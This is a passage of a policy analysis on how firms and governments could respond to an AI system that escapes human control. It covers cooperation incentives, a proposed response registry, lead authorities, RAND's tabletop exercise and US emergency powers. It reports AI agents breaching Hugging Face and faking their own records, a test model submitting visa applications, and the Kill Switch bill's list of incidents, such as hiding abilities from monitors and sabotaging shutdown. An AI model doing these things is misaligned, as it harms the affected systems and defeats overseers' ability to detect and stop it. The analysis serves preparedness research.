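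Firms that expect to deal with each other again have another reason to help, because a firm that refuses today may get no help when its own system escapes. In the example's units, if that help would spare the firm a loss of 10, then refusing to save 2 now leaves it worse off on average if it has more than a 20% chance of needing the help one day. The threat of being refused help is weaker in the worst emergencies, because the firms may doubt that there will be a next time.

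Rival firms already cooperate when a common problem hurts their business. Dagens PS's *AI-jättarna går samman för att motverka kinesiska kopior* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share technical signals through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to stop others from collecting and analysing their models' answers to make copies of the models. The companies particularly suspect Chinese developers. This suggests that American rivals can share warnings, but that cooperation with China would start with little trust.

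By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing how to coordinate on safety for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes negotiations between OpenAI and Anthropic over a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, which they had not completed at the time. People who had tested a competitor's model would be useful if it escaped, and they would already know whom to contact.

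The public commitments contain much less about helping others. In December, the White House and six companies agreed milestones concerning each company's own auditors, board committee and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). At a November meeting organised by the French president, developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Neither report mentions a duty to help a competitor.

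### The case for commitment in advance

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers have planned for prevention but neglected what happens when it fails. Their safety policies specify when a company must strengthen its own safeguards or withhold a model, but other companies can't tell from them what it would do in a shared emergency. Mengesha expects this gap to persist because everyone benefits from preparation but only a few pay for it. Firms also like to keep their intentions vague, which leaves them free to bargain with regulators and competitors.

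The paper is a conceptual argument that draws on other fields, with no formal model or new data. The closest it comes to direct evidence is the experiments it cites on climate cooperation, in which contributions collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold was. AI firms have a similar problem because they do not agree on what counts as a loss of control.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each one, what would trigger their response and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Participants might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the trigger in their own plan was met.

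The three-firm example suggests why this could work. In the weakest-link game, seeing credible plans from the other two could raise a firm's confidence above the 20% it needs. In the volunteer's dilemma, the plans could name the firm that goes first. A bond is stronger still, because it can make helping the better choice whatever the others do. If each firm stood to forfeit 3 by refusing, it would lose 13 by refusing if containment failed, but only 12 by helping in vain. For a best-shot job, only the designated firm should post the bond, because otherwise all three would do the same work.

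Agreeing early also helps because nobody yet knows whose system will escape. A firm that may end up either giving or needing help has reason to accept fair terms, whereas after an escape it would know which role it had. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) models this "veil of uncertainty", along with leadership, in cooperation between countries. It finds that suitable institutions can increase cooperation on jobs close to either of Hirshleifer's types.

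Commitments can still fail. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that others might then feel safer than they are. Someone must also decide when a bond's trigger has been met. OpenAI's staff saw a relevant alert in June and let the test continue, so a firm with money at stake could find reasons to wait. Conditional promises can also weaken safety. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's proposed framework would allow lower safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

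### How far the analogies carry

Mengesha takes one coordination device from each of three fields. The United States designates an agency for each critical infrastructure sector to bring owners and operators together. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain public health threats within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard severity scale for nuclear accidents, so that people in different countries can quickly understand how bad an event is.

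As the paper describes them, all three devices mainly get information to the right people. They are good precedents for warning others about an escaped AI and describing it in common terms, but weaker evidence that a company would spend its own money or switch off its own servers to deal with a competitor's failure. Even the duty to report is only partly reassuring, because Mengesha concedes that countries' capacity to carry out the health regulations lags behind their formal commitments.

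Mengesha also lists several ways in which AI is harder. Its incidents cross sector boundaries and do not fit neatly into categories. There may be too little time to learn from early mistakes, whereas the older systems developed over decades, during which the participants came to trust one another. Unlike a virus or a damaged reactor, an escaped AI might also be able to read the response plan if it got into one participant's files. Mengesha would restrict access to the detailed plans, which would reduce this danger but leave fewer outsiders able to check whether the promises are real.

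Because a worldwide agreement is unlikely now, Mengesha would start with national registries, groups of laboratories or pairs of friendly governments, and connect them later. Some experiments support growing this way. In laboratory weakest-link games, large groups have coordinated well when they started small and added members who could see the group's record, but have failed when newcomers could not see it. A small coalition could immediately take on a best-shot job, such as finding a detection method, but it could not close every server, because the AI might be running in a country that had not joined.

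## Who would direct the defence within a country?

A government can appoint a lead authority, the person or body entitled to set priorities and settle disputes during a response. The United States does not appear to have appointed one for an escaped AI. Several US agencies could each direct part of the defence, mostly on government computers. In 2026 the Trump administration created two bodies with AI in mind, a clearinghouse for software flaws called Gold Eagle and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, but both mainly gather information and give advice.

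| Body | What it can do on its own authority | What it can advise or pass on |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, the cybersecurity agency | Order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems | Warnings and help for companies that want them |
| NSA, the signals intelligence agency | Help defend military and intelligence systems | Intelligence and security guidance |
| FBI | Investigate, and search or seize with a court's approval | Findings that help victims |
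| National Security Council | Settle disputes between agencies on the President's behalf | Options for the President |
| Gold Eagle | Nothing | Sorted reports of software flaws, and repairs for them |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing announced so far | Recommendations on reporting and response |

### The American agencies

The nearest thing to a standing plan is Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Barack Obama issued in 2016 for serious cyber incidents. Under it, the FBI leads the search for whoever is responsible, the Department of Homeland Security (now acting through CISA) helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. After a significant incident, these agencies form a coordination group, while officials around the National Security Council handle policy questions. The group does not command its members, because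 each agency keeps its own authority. A private victim also stays in charge of its own machines.

If officials had followed this plan in July, the FBI would have tried to identify the intruder and CISA would have offered to help Hugging Face. The plan would not have given either agency the right to tell OpenAI to stop its tests, even if they had known to call OpenAI.

Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 does little to change this. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no commander for an incident and divides the defence of government networks among several officials. The Secretary of War is responsible for the military's systems, for example, while CISA issues binding directives for civilian agencies. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified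 test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then choose to let the government examine such a model before release, but the order gives the NSA no power to shut one down.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that the NSA, CISA and NIST, the federal standards institute, issued on 16 October for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI is the source. The July attack was both, so a victim such as Hugging Face would report a break-in, a developer such as OpenAI would report misbehaving agents, and the two reports could easily go to different officials.

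In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI and acts as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force could keep investigators from interfering with one another's work. But according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force's founding memorandum concentrates on people and governments that misuse AI, and an escaped AI may have nobody behind it to prosecute.

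### Gold Eagle

The White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, on 14 July, the day after OpenAI's agents lost their access to Hugging Face. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Treasury leads it, with help from CISA and the Department of War. It exists because AI tools now find flaws faster than people can sort through the reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes the ones that qualify to CISA's existing system for handling flaws. The June order also makes the clearinghouse responsible for coordinating scans for flaws and deciding which repairs are most urgent.

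The White House (2026) promised repairs "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts interviewed in Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought such promises overblown, though they expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle also depends on volunteers, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that companies have no duty to report anything to it.

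During an escape, Gold Eagle would be most useful if the AI kept getting into systems through the same unknown flaw, because Gold Eagle could help spread the repair. It would be less useful if the AI used login credentials like those that OpenAI's agents found openly available online, since a software repair does not cancel a stolen password. Gold Eagle also could not make anybody switch off a server. On its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page, CISA cites its authority to detect and receive information about security flaws that affect critical infrastructure.

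### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says they will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and recommend better ways to respond, including by using powers the agencies already have. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted at the time that Trump had not said what powers the Force itself would have.

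The leaders adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

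Clayton's office does not give him the missing powers. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* (2021) begins with his duty to ensure that the President and department heads receive intelligence. He would be well placed to tell everyone what was happening, but he does not command CISA's or the FBI's responders. His influence would come from Trump, who can give the agencies orders. This could work well if Trump backed him quickly, but badly if the four leaders disagreed or an agency head took a different plan to Trump.

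None of the four runs CISA or the FBI, which would do much of the work. Ferguson's position creates another difficulty, because the FTC can investigate the companies whose early warnings the Force wants.

Responders who need to understand an unfamiliar model overnight would also benefit from knowing which experts to call, but that is harder when staff keep changing. Lau and colleagues report that in July the director of NIST's centre for testing AI models left after three months in the job.

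The House also has a new cross-party caucus that, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), plans to serve as a "rapid-response body" when AI systems malfunction. Its members would use their contacts to find out what had happened and then inform Congress, but they would have no part in stopping the AI.

### The United Kingdom, the European Union and China

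In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre leads the technical response to major cyber incidents and the National Crime Agency leads the criminal investigation. The government expects one ministry to take the lead in each kind of emergency. When several ministries are involved, they meet in COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis committee. The technology ministry, which houses the AI Security Institute, might at first lead the response to an escaped AI, but the health ministry would have a strong claim to lead once hospitals began to fail. The Institute knows the leading models well and could offer expertise, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a company to act.

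The European Union leaves most of the response to its 27 member states. Under its NIS 2 Directive, each state names its own incident response teams and an authority for managing large cyber crises. A network of these authorities, EU-CyCLONe, helps them reach a shared understanding of the situation and prepares decisions for politicians, but it has no power to give orders. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of the most capable models, so it would have direct contact with Firm A, but it has no engineers to send to an attacked hospital in Lyon.

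China comes closest to having a single command, at least on paper. Its national emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents, published in 2017, makes the Cyberspace Administration of China the overall coordinator, while the public security and industry ministries handle their own areas. For the most serious of the plan's four classes of incident, the government sets up a national headquarters to direct the response. The plan predates AI agents, and even with a clear chain of command, local officials or companies may not report bad news upward.

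### What the readiness figures measure

A lead authority can only direct a response to an incident it knows about. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examines how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge led the project.

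The assessors scored each country on 22 indicators grouped into six dimensions. They define "readiness" as arrangements that an outsider can verify, including laws, institutions, technical standards, model tests, incident reporting and international cooperation. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on testing models, verifying that companies comply with the rules and holding people accountable.

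At most seven of the 24 countries (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessors also found clear gaps in emergency response, post-incident reviews and cross-border exercises. A typical country in the sample therefore seems to have somebody responsible for AI, but no reliable way for that person to learn that something has gone wrong.

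These criteria suit ordinary regulation better than an emergency. They would give a country no credit for a good secret plan, but might give it credit for a published plan that nobody had rehearsed. The study leaves out military uses of AI and defines an AI incident by consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption to infrastructure. An AI that had copied itself onto rented servers but not yet harmed anyone might not qualify, although the American agencies would call this a control incident.

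The assessors warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking. The results can't show, for example, whether British officials would stop an escaped AI sooner than Chinese ones.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

Smith and colleagues ran RAND's exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. A facilitator acted as the National Security Advisor, and the participants played the cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council's senior committee. Each group had 11 to 14 members. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the other 33.

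The crisis began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports described similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

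The preferred response depended on whom the participants blamed:

- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They would build a broad international coalition and want China in it.
- **An AI that nobody controlled.** They would need China's help quickly to lock down networks.

The participants saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. So they also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Once they knew that AI agents were behind the attack, all four groups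 wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, and neither reached agreement. Some participants thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others feared that this would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

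What the committee did not know may be the most useful finding for deciding who should lead. All four groups wanted to shut down particular systems, but they did not know which ones were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. When they wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They recognised they would need the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run the machines. They were also unsure whether the government should build its own team to analyse the AI or rely on the AI companies, which employ most of the experts.

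The exercise was too small and artificial to show what a real committee would do. The third group included only one current or former official, and nine of its 12 members were junior analysts. The researchers made small changes to the scenario between runs and picked out the main issues from notes, without reporting any votes. Everyone played the American side, so nobody represented a Chinese government deciding whether to help. Participants also got a firm answer about the attacker after a week in the scenario, whereas OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in a much smaller incident.

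The exercise didn't compare ways of organising a response either. The committee was in charge from the start, and the researchers list no AI company staff among the participants. The exercise shows that people at the top would lack important information, but it can't show whether an AI company or a hosting firm would have done better.

Companies did take part in two earlier exercises run by CISA. The first, in June 2024, was the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies met at a Microsoft site in Virginia and spent four hours discussing an invented case. The second, in September 2024, took place at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, and used an incident in the financial sector. Both exercises informed a playbook for sharing information. They are useful precedents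 for bringing companies and officials together, but they dealt with the security of AI systems that people were using, and no participant had to decide how to stop an AI that was running on somebody else's machines.

### One commander, a joint cell or separate defenders

A country could put one official in command, create a joint cell in which firms and agencies decide together, or let each defender act separately and share information.

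Suppose there is a warning that an escaped AI is running on certain servers at three hosting companies, and somebody must decide whether to switch those servers off. Anyone who examines the evidence judges correctly 80% of the time, whether the warning is true or false, and people's mistakes are independent. The joint cell has three members, decides by majority and can bind all three companies.

| Who decides | Warning true: all three companies switch off | Warning false: at least one switches off | Warning false: all three switch off |
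|---|---|---|---|
| Each company separately | 51% | 49% | 1% |
| One commander | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Joint cell | 90% | 10% | 10% |

If the three companies decide separately, all three must judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. The cell needs at least two of its three members to be correct, which has a probability of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. Separate companies often fail to close every server, but they almost never all close them for nothing. A commander is more likely than separate companies to close every server when needed, but a mistaken order affects every customer at once. The cell does better than the commander both when closure is needed and when it isn't, because its members can outvote one who is wrong.

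This advantage depends on the members having separate evidence. If the AI has forged a log that all three rely on, they will probably make the same mistake, and the cell is no better than one commander. OpenAI's agents faked some of their own records, so this is plausible. A good cell would include someone with the developer's logs, someone with the hosting company's records and someone with the victim's, rather than three officials reading the same summary. A commander who could see all the evidence might also judge correctly much more than 80% of the time, which would shrink or erase the cell's advantage.

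Separate teams have a clearer advantage when one success is enough. If three teams try different ways of detecting the AI and each has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78%. A commander who told everyone to use the same method could lose this advantage. It would be better to let the teams work independently and require them to share what they find.

The need for speed is a reason to let the people who run the machines direct the defence. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, but Hugging Face could start fixing its flaws without asking a committee. If each repair had needed approval from Washington, the agents would have had more time. However, when the machines have many owners, it can be faster to have a commander with recognised authority, who can make one decision instead of persuading each company in turn.

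People who work directly with the machines also know things that a commander does not. A hosting company may know that a suspicious server runs a hospital's appointment system, and may be able to isolate the intruder without interrupting that system. But local staff can miss the larger pattern, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they let the test continue in June. Better local judgement might not have been enough without somebody whose job was to combine the reports.

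The most dangerous mistakes are those only a powerful decision-maker can make. A president who wrongly blames China might move warships and lose the cooperation needed to stop the AI, while a hosting company that makes the same mistake might only publish an embarrassing statement. This is a good reason to have several people check the attribution independently before any step against another country. The risk of blaming the wrong attacker is a weaker reason to delay isolating a suspicious data centre, because people can usually reverse that step and RAND's participants favoured it whoever the attacker was.

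A named official would be easier to hold accountable than a cell or a set of separate defenders. If a shutdown cuts off a hospital, patients and Congress should be able to find out who ordered it and why. When a cell decides by majority, its members can more easily blame each other, and those from companies have conflicts of interest. The developer of the escaped AI may argue for a narrow shutdown to protect its business, while a rival may gain from a broad one. Separate defenders answer only for their own machines, so nobody is responsible for a server that they all overlook.

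Companies can still help without having a vote. In March 2021, after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, the White House invited private companies into the government's coordination group for the first time. Microsoft's engineers knew the software better than any official. However, the intruders came from outside and Microsoft wanted them gone, so the case does not show how a company would behave if its own AI were the intruder and the easiest remedy were bad for its business.

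The World Internet Conference paper proposes that each party's responsibility should match its actual control, access to information and ability to respond. In an escape, this favours dividing authority. Owners would isolate their own machines as soon as they had good reason to, and a joint cell would compare evidence and agree on the order of work. One official would decide on measures that harm people outside the affected companies, such as shutting down a cloud region, and would have to record the reasons.

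In the United States, CISA looks like the best host for the cell, because it already works with victims and receives reports of flaws. CISA would be a poor choice to make the larger decisions alone, since its binding directives cover only civilian federal agencies. The National Security Council could put those decisions to the President, but RAND's exercise suggests that its members would struggle without the cell's detailed knowledge. Clayton could take the lead if Trump gave him clear authority over the agencies, but he would still need CISA's contacts and the companies' engineers.

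Whoever takes the role will need a deputy who can make decisions at any hour and a way to reach people if the usual networks fail. In one of RAND's four runs, participants realised that an AI as widespread as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Owners who could not reach the official would need to know beforehand which machines they could switch off without permission.

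## What emergency powers could a government use?

Whoever directs the defence may need a company to do something it does not want to do. One firm might refuse to withdraw a profitable model, or a hosting company might want a court order before it cuts off a paying customer. The US government has several powers it could try, but Congress created them for other purposes, such as arms production and trade with hostile countries. None of them gives an official a general right to shut down an AI.

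| US power | What it does | Main legal test | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Stops a firm from supplying a technology to foreigners | The rules cover the technology, and supplying it counts as an export | Commerce Department | Hours |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocks dealings that involve foreign people or property | A declared emergency over an unusual threat, largely from abroad | President, usually through the Treasury | Same day if a suitable emergency already exists |
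| Defense Production Act | Puts the government's orders ahead of a firm's other business | The order promotes national defence | President, through agencies | Hours to weeks |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Closes or takes over communications networks | For cables, a proclaimed war or threat of war | President | Unknown, because no President has used it on the internet |
| Court warrant | Lets the FBI delete malicious code from private computers | Probable cause linking the computers to a crime | Judge, at the FBI's request | Days or longer to prepare |

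### Ordering a firm to stop

The Commerce Department can act fastest. It controls exports of sensitive technology and can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for certain transfers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes these letters as an increasingly common tool and mentions earlier ones to Nvidia about its exports to China.

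Congress has exempted export decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A company could still argue that the Commerce Department had gone beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, but its case would be harder to make.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the US President block transactions involving foreign people or property. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. Barack Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors have kept renewing it, so the Treasury might be able to act within a day. For example, it could freeze a foreign account that an escaped AI was using to pay for servers.

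The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires a foreign threat, and an AI that an American firm built and lost is not obviously one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out another limit, the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" from controls under IEEPA and might cover a model's answers. Judges rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they examine what the law lets the President do about it. In February 2026, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

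### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used an export letter to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, although neither had escaped. Officials worried that people might use a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, to make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks.

According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he did not think a narrow jailbreak justified removing them for everyone.

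According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter barred all foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, and even if they worked for Anthropic. It did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

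The two sides disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the questions were ones ordinary defenders would ask.

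Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had relied on two provisions. One restricts exports that could help military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from all countries. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Both raise the question of whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce's rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. However, a customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

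The government could reply that customers can extract some of Fable 5's abilities by training their own model on a large number of its answers. The essay counters that someone with an ordinary finished program can sometimes work backwards to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. He suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped somebody build a cyber weapon. The letter covered whole models and did not mention particular answers, so the essay's more sceptical view now looks stronger.

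No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with some developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington, saying the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order. The company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both the export-control law and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane explain, which left the government free to issue a similar order again.

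White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 approved American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had blocked the particular jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company did not keep its commitments.

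Critics objected to the order's scope and effects as well as its legal theory. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and asked why Commerce had singled out one company. R Street worried that the government could now shut down a model whenever somebody reported a flaw. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the order hurt people using the models to defend computer systems. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for the order's legal basis.

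The case shows that a government can improvise a shutdown in hours if the company controls its servers and obeys. Correcting a mistake can take longer. Anthropic's ordinary customers waited 18 days for access, and no judge had ruled by then. The order was also badly suited to an escape because it restricted who could use the models. Anthropic shut them down completely because it could not check users' nationality, and a company that could check might have kept running the same models for Americans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran inside OpenAI's own tests, so a ban on foreign customers would not have stopped them.

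### Ordering a firm to help

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. The order must be "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act defines national defence to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so an order responding to an attack on power companies or hospitals would probably qualify. Companies normally have several working days to accept or reject an order, but Commerce Department rules let an agency demand an answer within six hours when it is responding to an emergency that has already happened.

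An agency could use such an order to buy computing time from a cloud company or access to Firm B's best model. It would have more trouble getting Firm B's engineers to study Firm A's agent, because the rules let a company reject an order for a service it doesn't supply. The Act's own penalties for wilful disobedience, a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, would not deter a large company, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

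A company that wants to help might still prefer to receive an order, because the Act protects it from paying damages for contracts it breaks in order to comply. This protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. For a hosting company that has to disconnect hundreds of customers, the protection could be worth more than the payment.

The government cannot count on the Act being in force. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reports that a later stopgap bill extended it. Trump signed that bill on 2 September 2026, and the extension apparently runs only to 11 December. In late October 2026, The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* said that Congress still had to decide what to do about the authorities expiring on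 11 December.

During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably still place priority orders under some existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*. The government could therefore prepare by signing contracts with cloud companies while the Act is in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that survive a lapse, including the protection from damages and the section on voluntary agreements between competitors.

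### Taking over computing power or networks

The original Defense Production Act let the President requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. He can still allocate materials, services and facilities, which might let him reserve part of a cloud company's capacity for the defenders. To control how the civilian market distributes something, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without causing serious hardship.

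A pending reform bill would limit this kind of control to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would also extend the whole Act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The one-year limit would do little to restrain an emergency order, since losing computing power for even a month could ruin a small company.

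Courts have undone a seizure before. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks, because Congress had not given him that power. This was quick for the Court, but an AI or a mistaken seizure could do a lot of damage in that time.

Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the President more power over networks. If he proclaims a national emergency, he can close radio stations or put them under government control, and "radio stations" might include mobile masts and satellite links. To do the same with cables and other wired facilities, he must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States. The government must pay compensation in either case. Courts have not decided whether a data centre counts as a facility for wire communication.

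The war requirement is poorly suited to an AI that nobody controls. It also gives officials a reason to describe the escape as an attack by another country, because that would let them use the stronger power. A President who proclaimed a threat of war just to close some cables could lose the Chinese help that RAND's participants thought they would need.

### Deleting an AI from private machines

The FBI can remove malicious code from computers without their owners' permission if it has a judge's warrant. Since December 2016, a single federal judge has been able to approve a remote search of hacked computers across the country, provided they are in at least five judicial districts. The FBI must show probable cause that it will find evidence of a crime or something used to commit one.

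In April 2021 a court in Houston let the FBI clean hundreds of computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hackers had installed web shells, small programs that let them control a computer from outside. The FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the computer delete it. The owners still had to fix the underlying flaw, and the FBI did not look for anything else the hackers had left. In a larger operation that ended in January 2025, the FBI deleted PlugX, a spying program that Chinese hackers had used, from about 4,200 American computers. The operation took around four months and required nine warrants.

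In both operations, the FBI knew exactly which program it was looking for, and the program deleted itself on command. An escaped AI could rename its files or move to other computers while agents were still testing their command. A judge can approve a warrant quickly, but agents need time to make sure they will not damage the computers or delete data by mistake, since a court cannot restore lost data.

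Investigators could also struggle to get warrants that require evidence of a crime. American computer-crime law punishes people, and if an AI escaped by accident, there may be nobody who committed an offence. The FBI could probably get a warrant in the first few days, when the intruder still looks like a human hacker, but its legal position could weaken as it learned more about what had happened.

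### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create an emergency power specifically for AI. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The main argument for the bill, given in *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill* from Lieu's office, is that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that has escaped human control.

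The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to do any of these things after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event would qualify:

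- The system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

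The Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable and preserve the weights and records. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, a much stronger threat than anything in the Defense Production Act.

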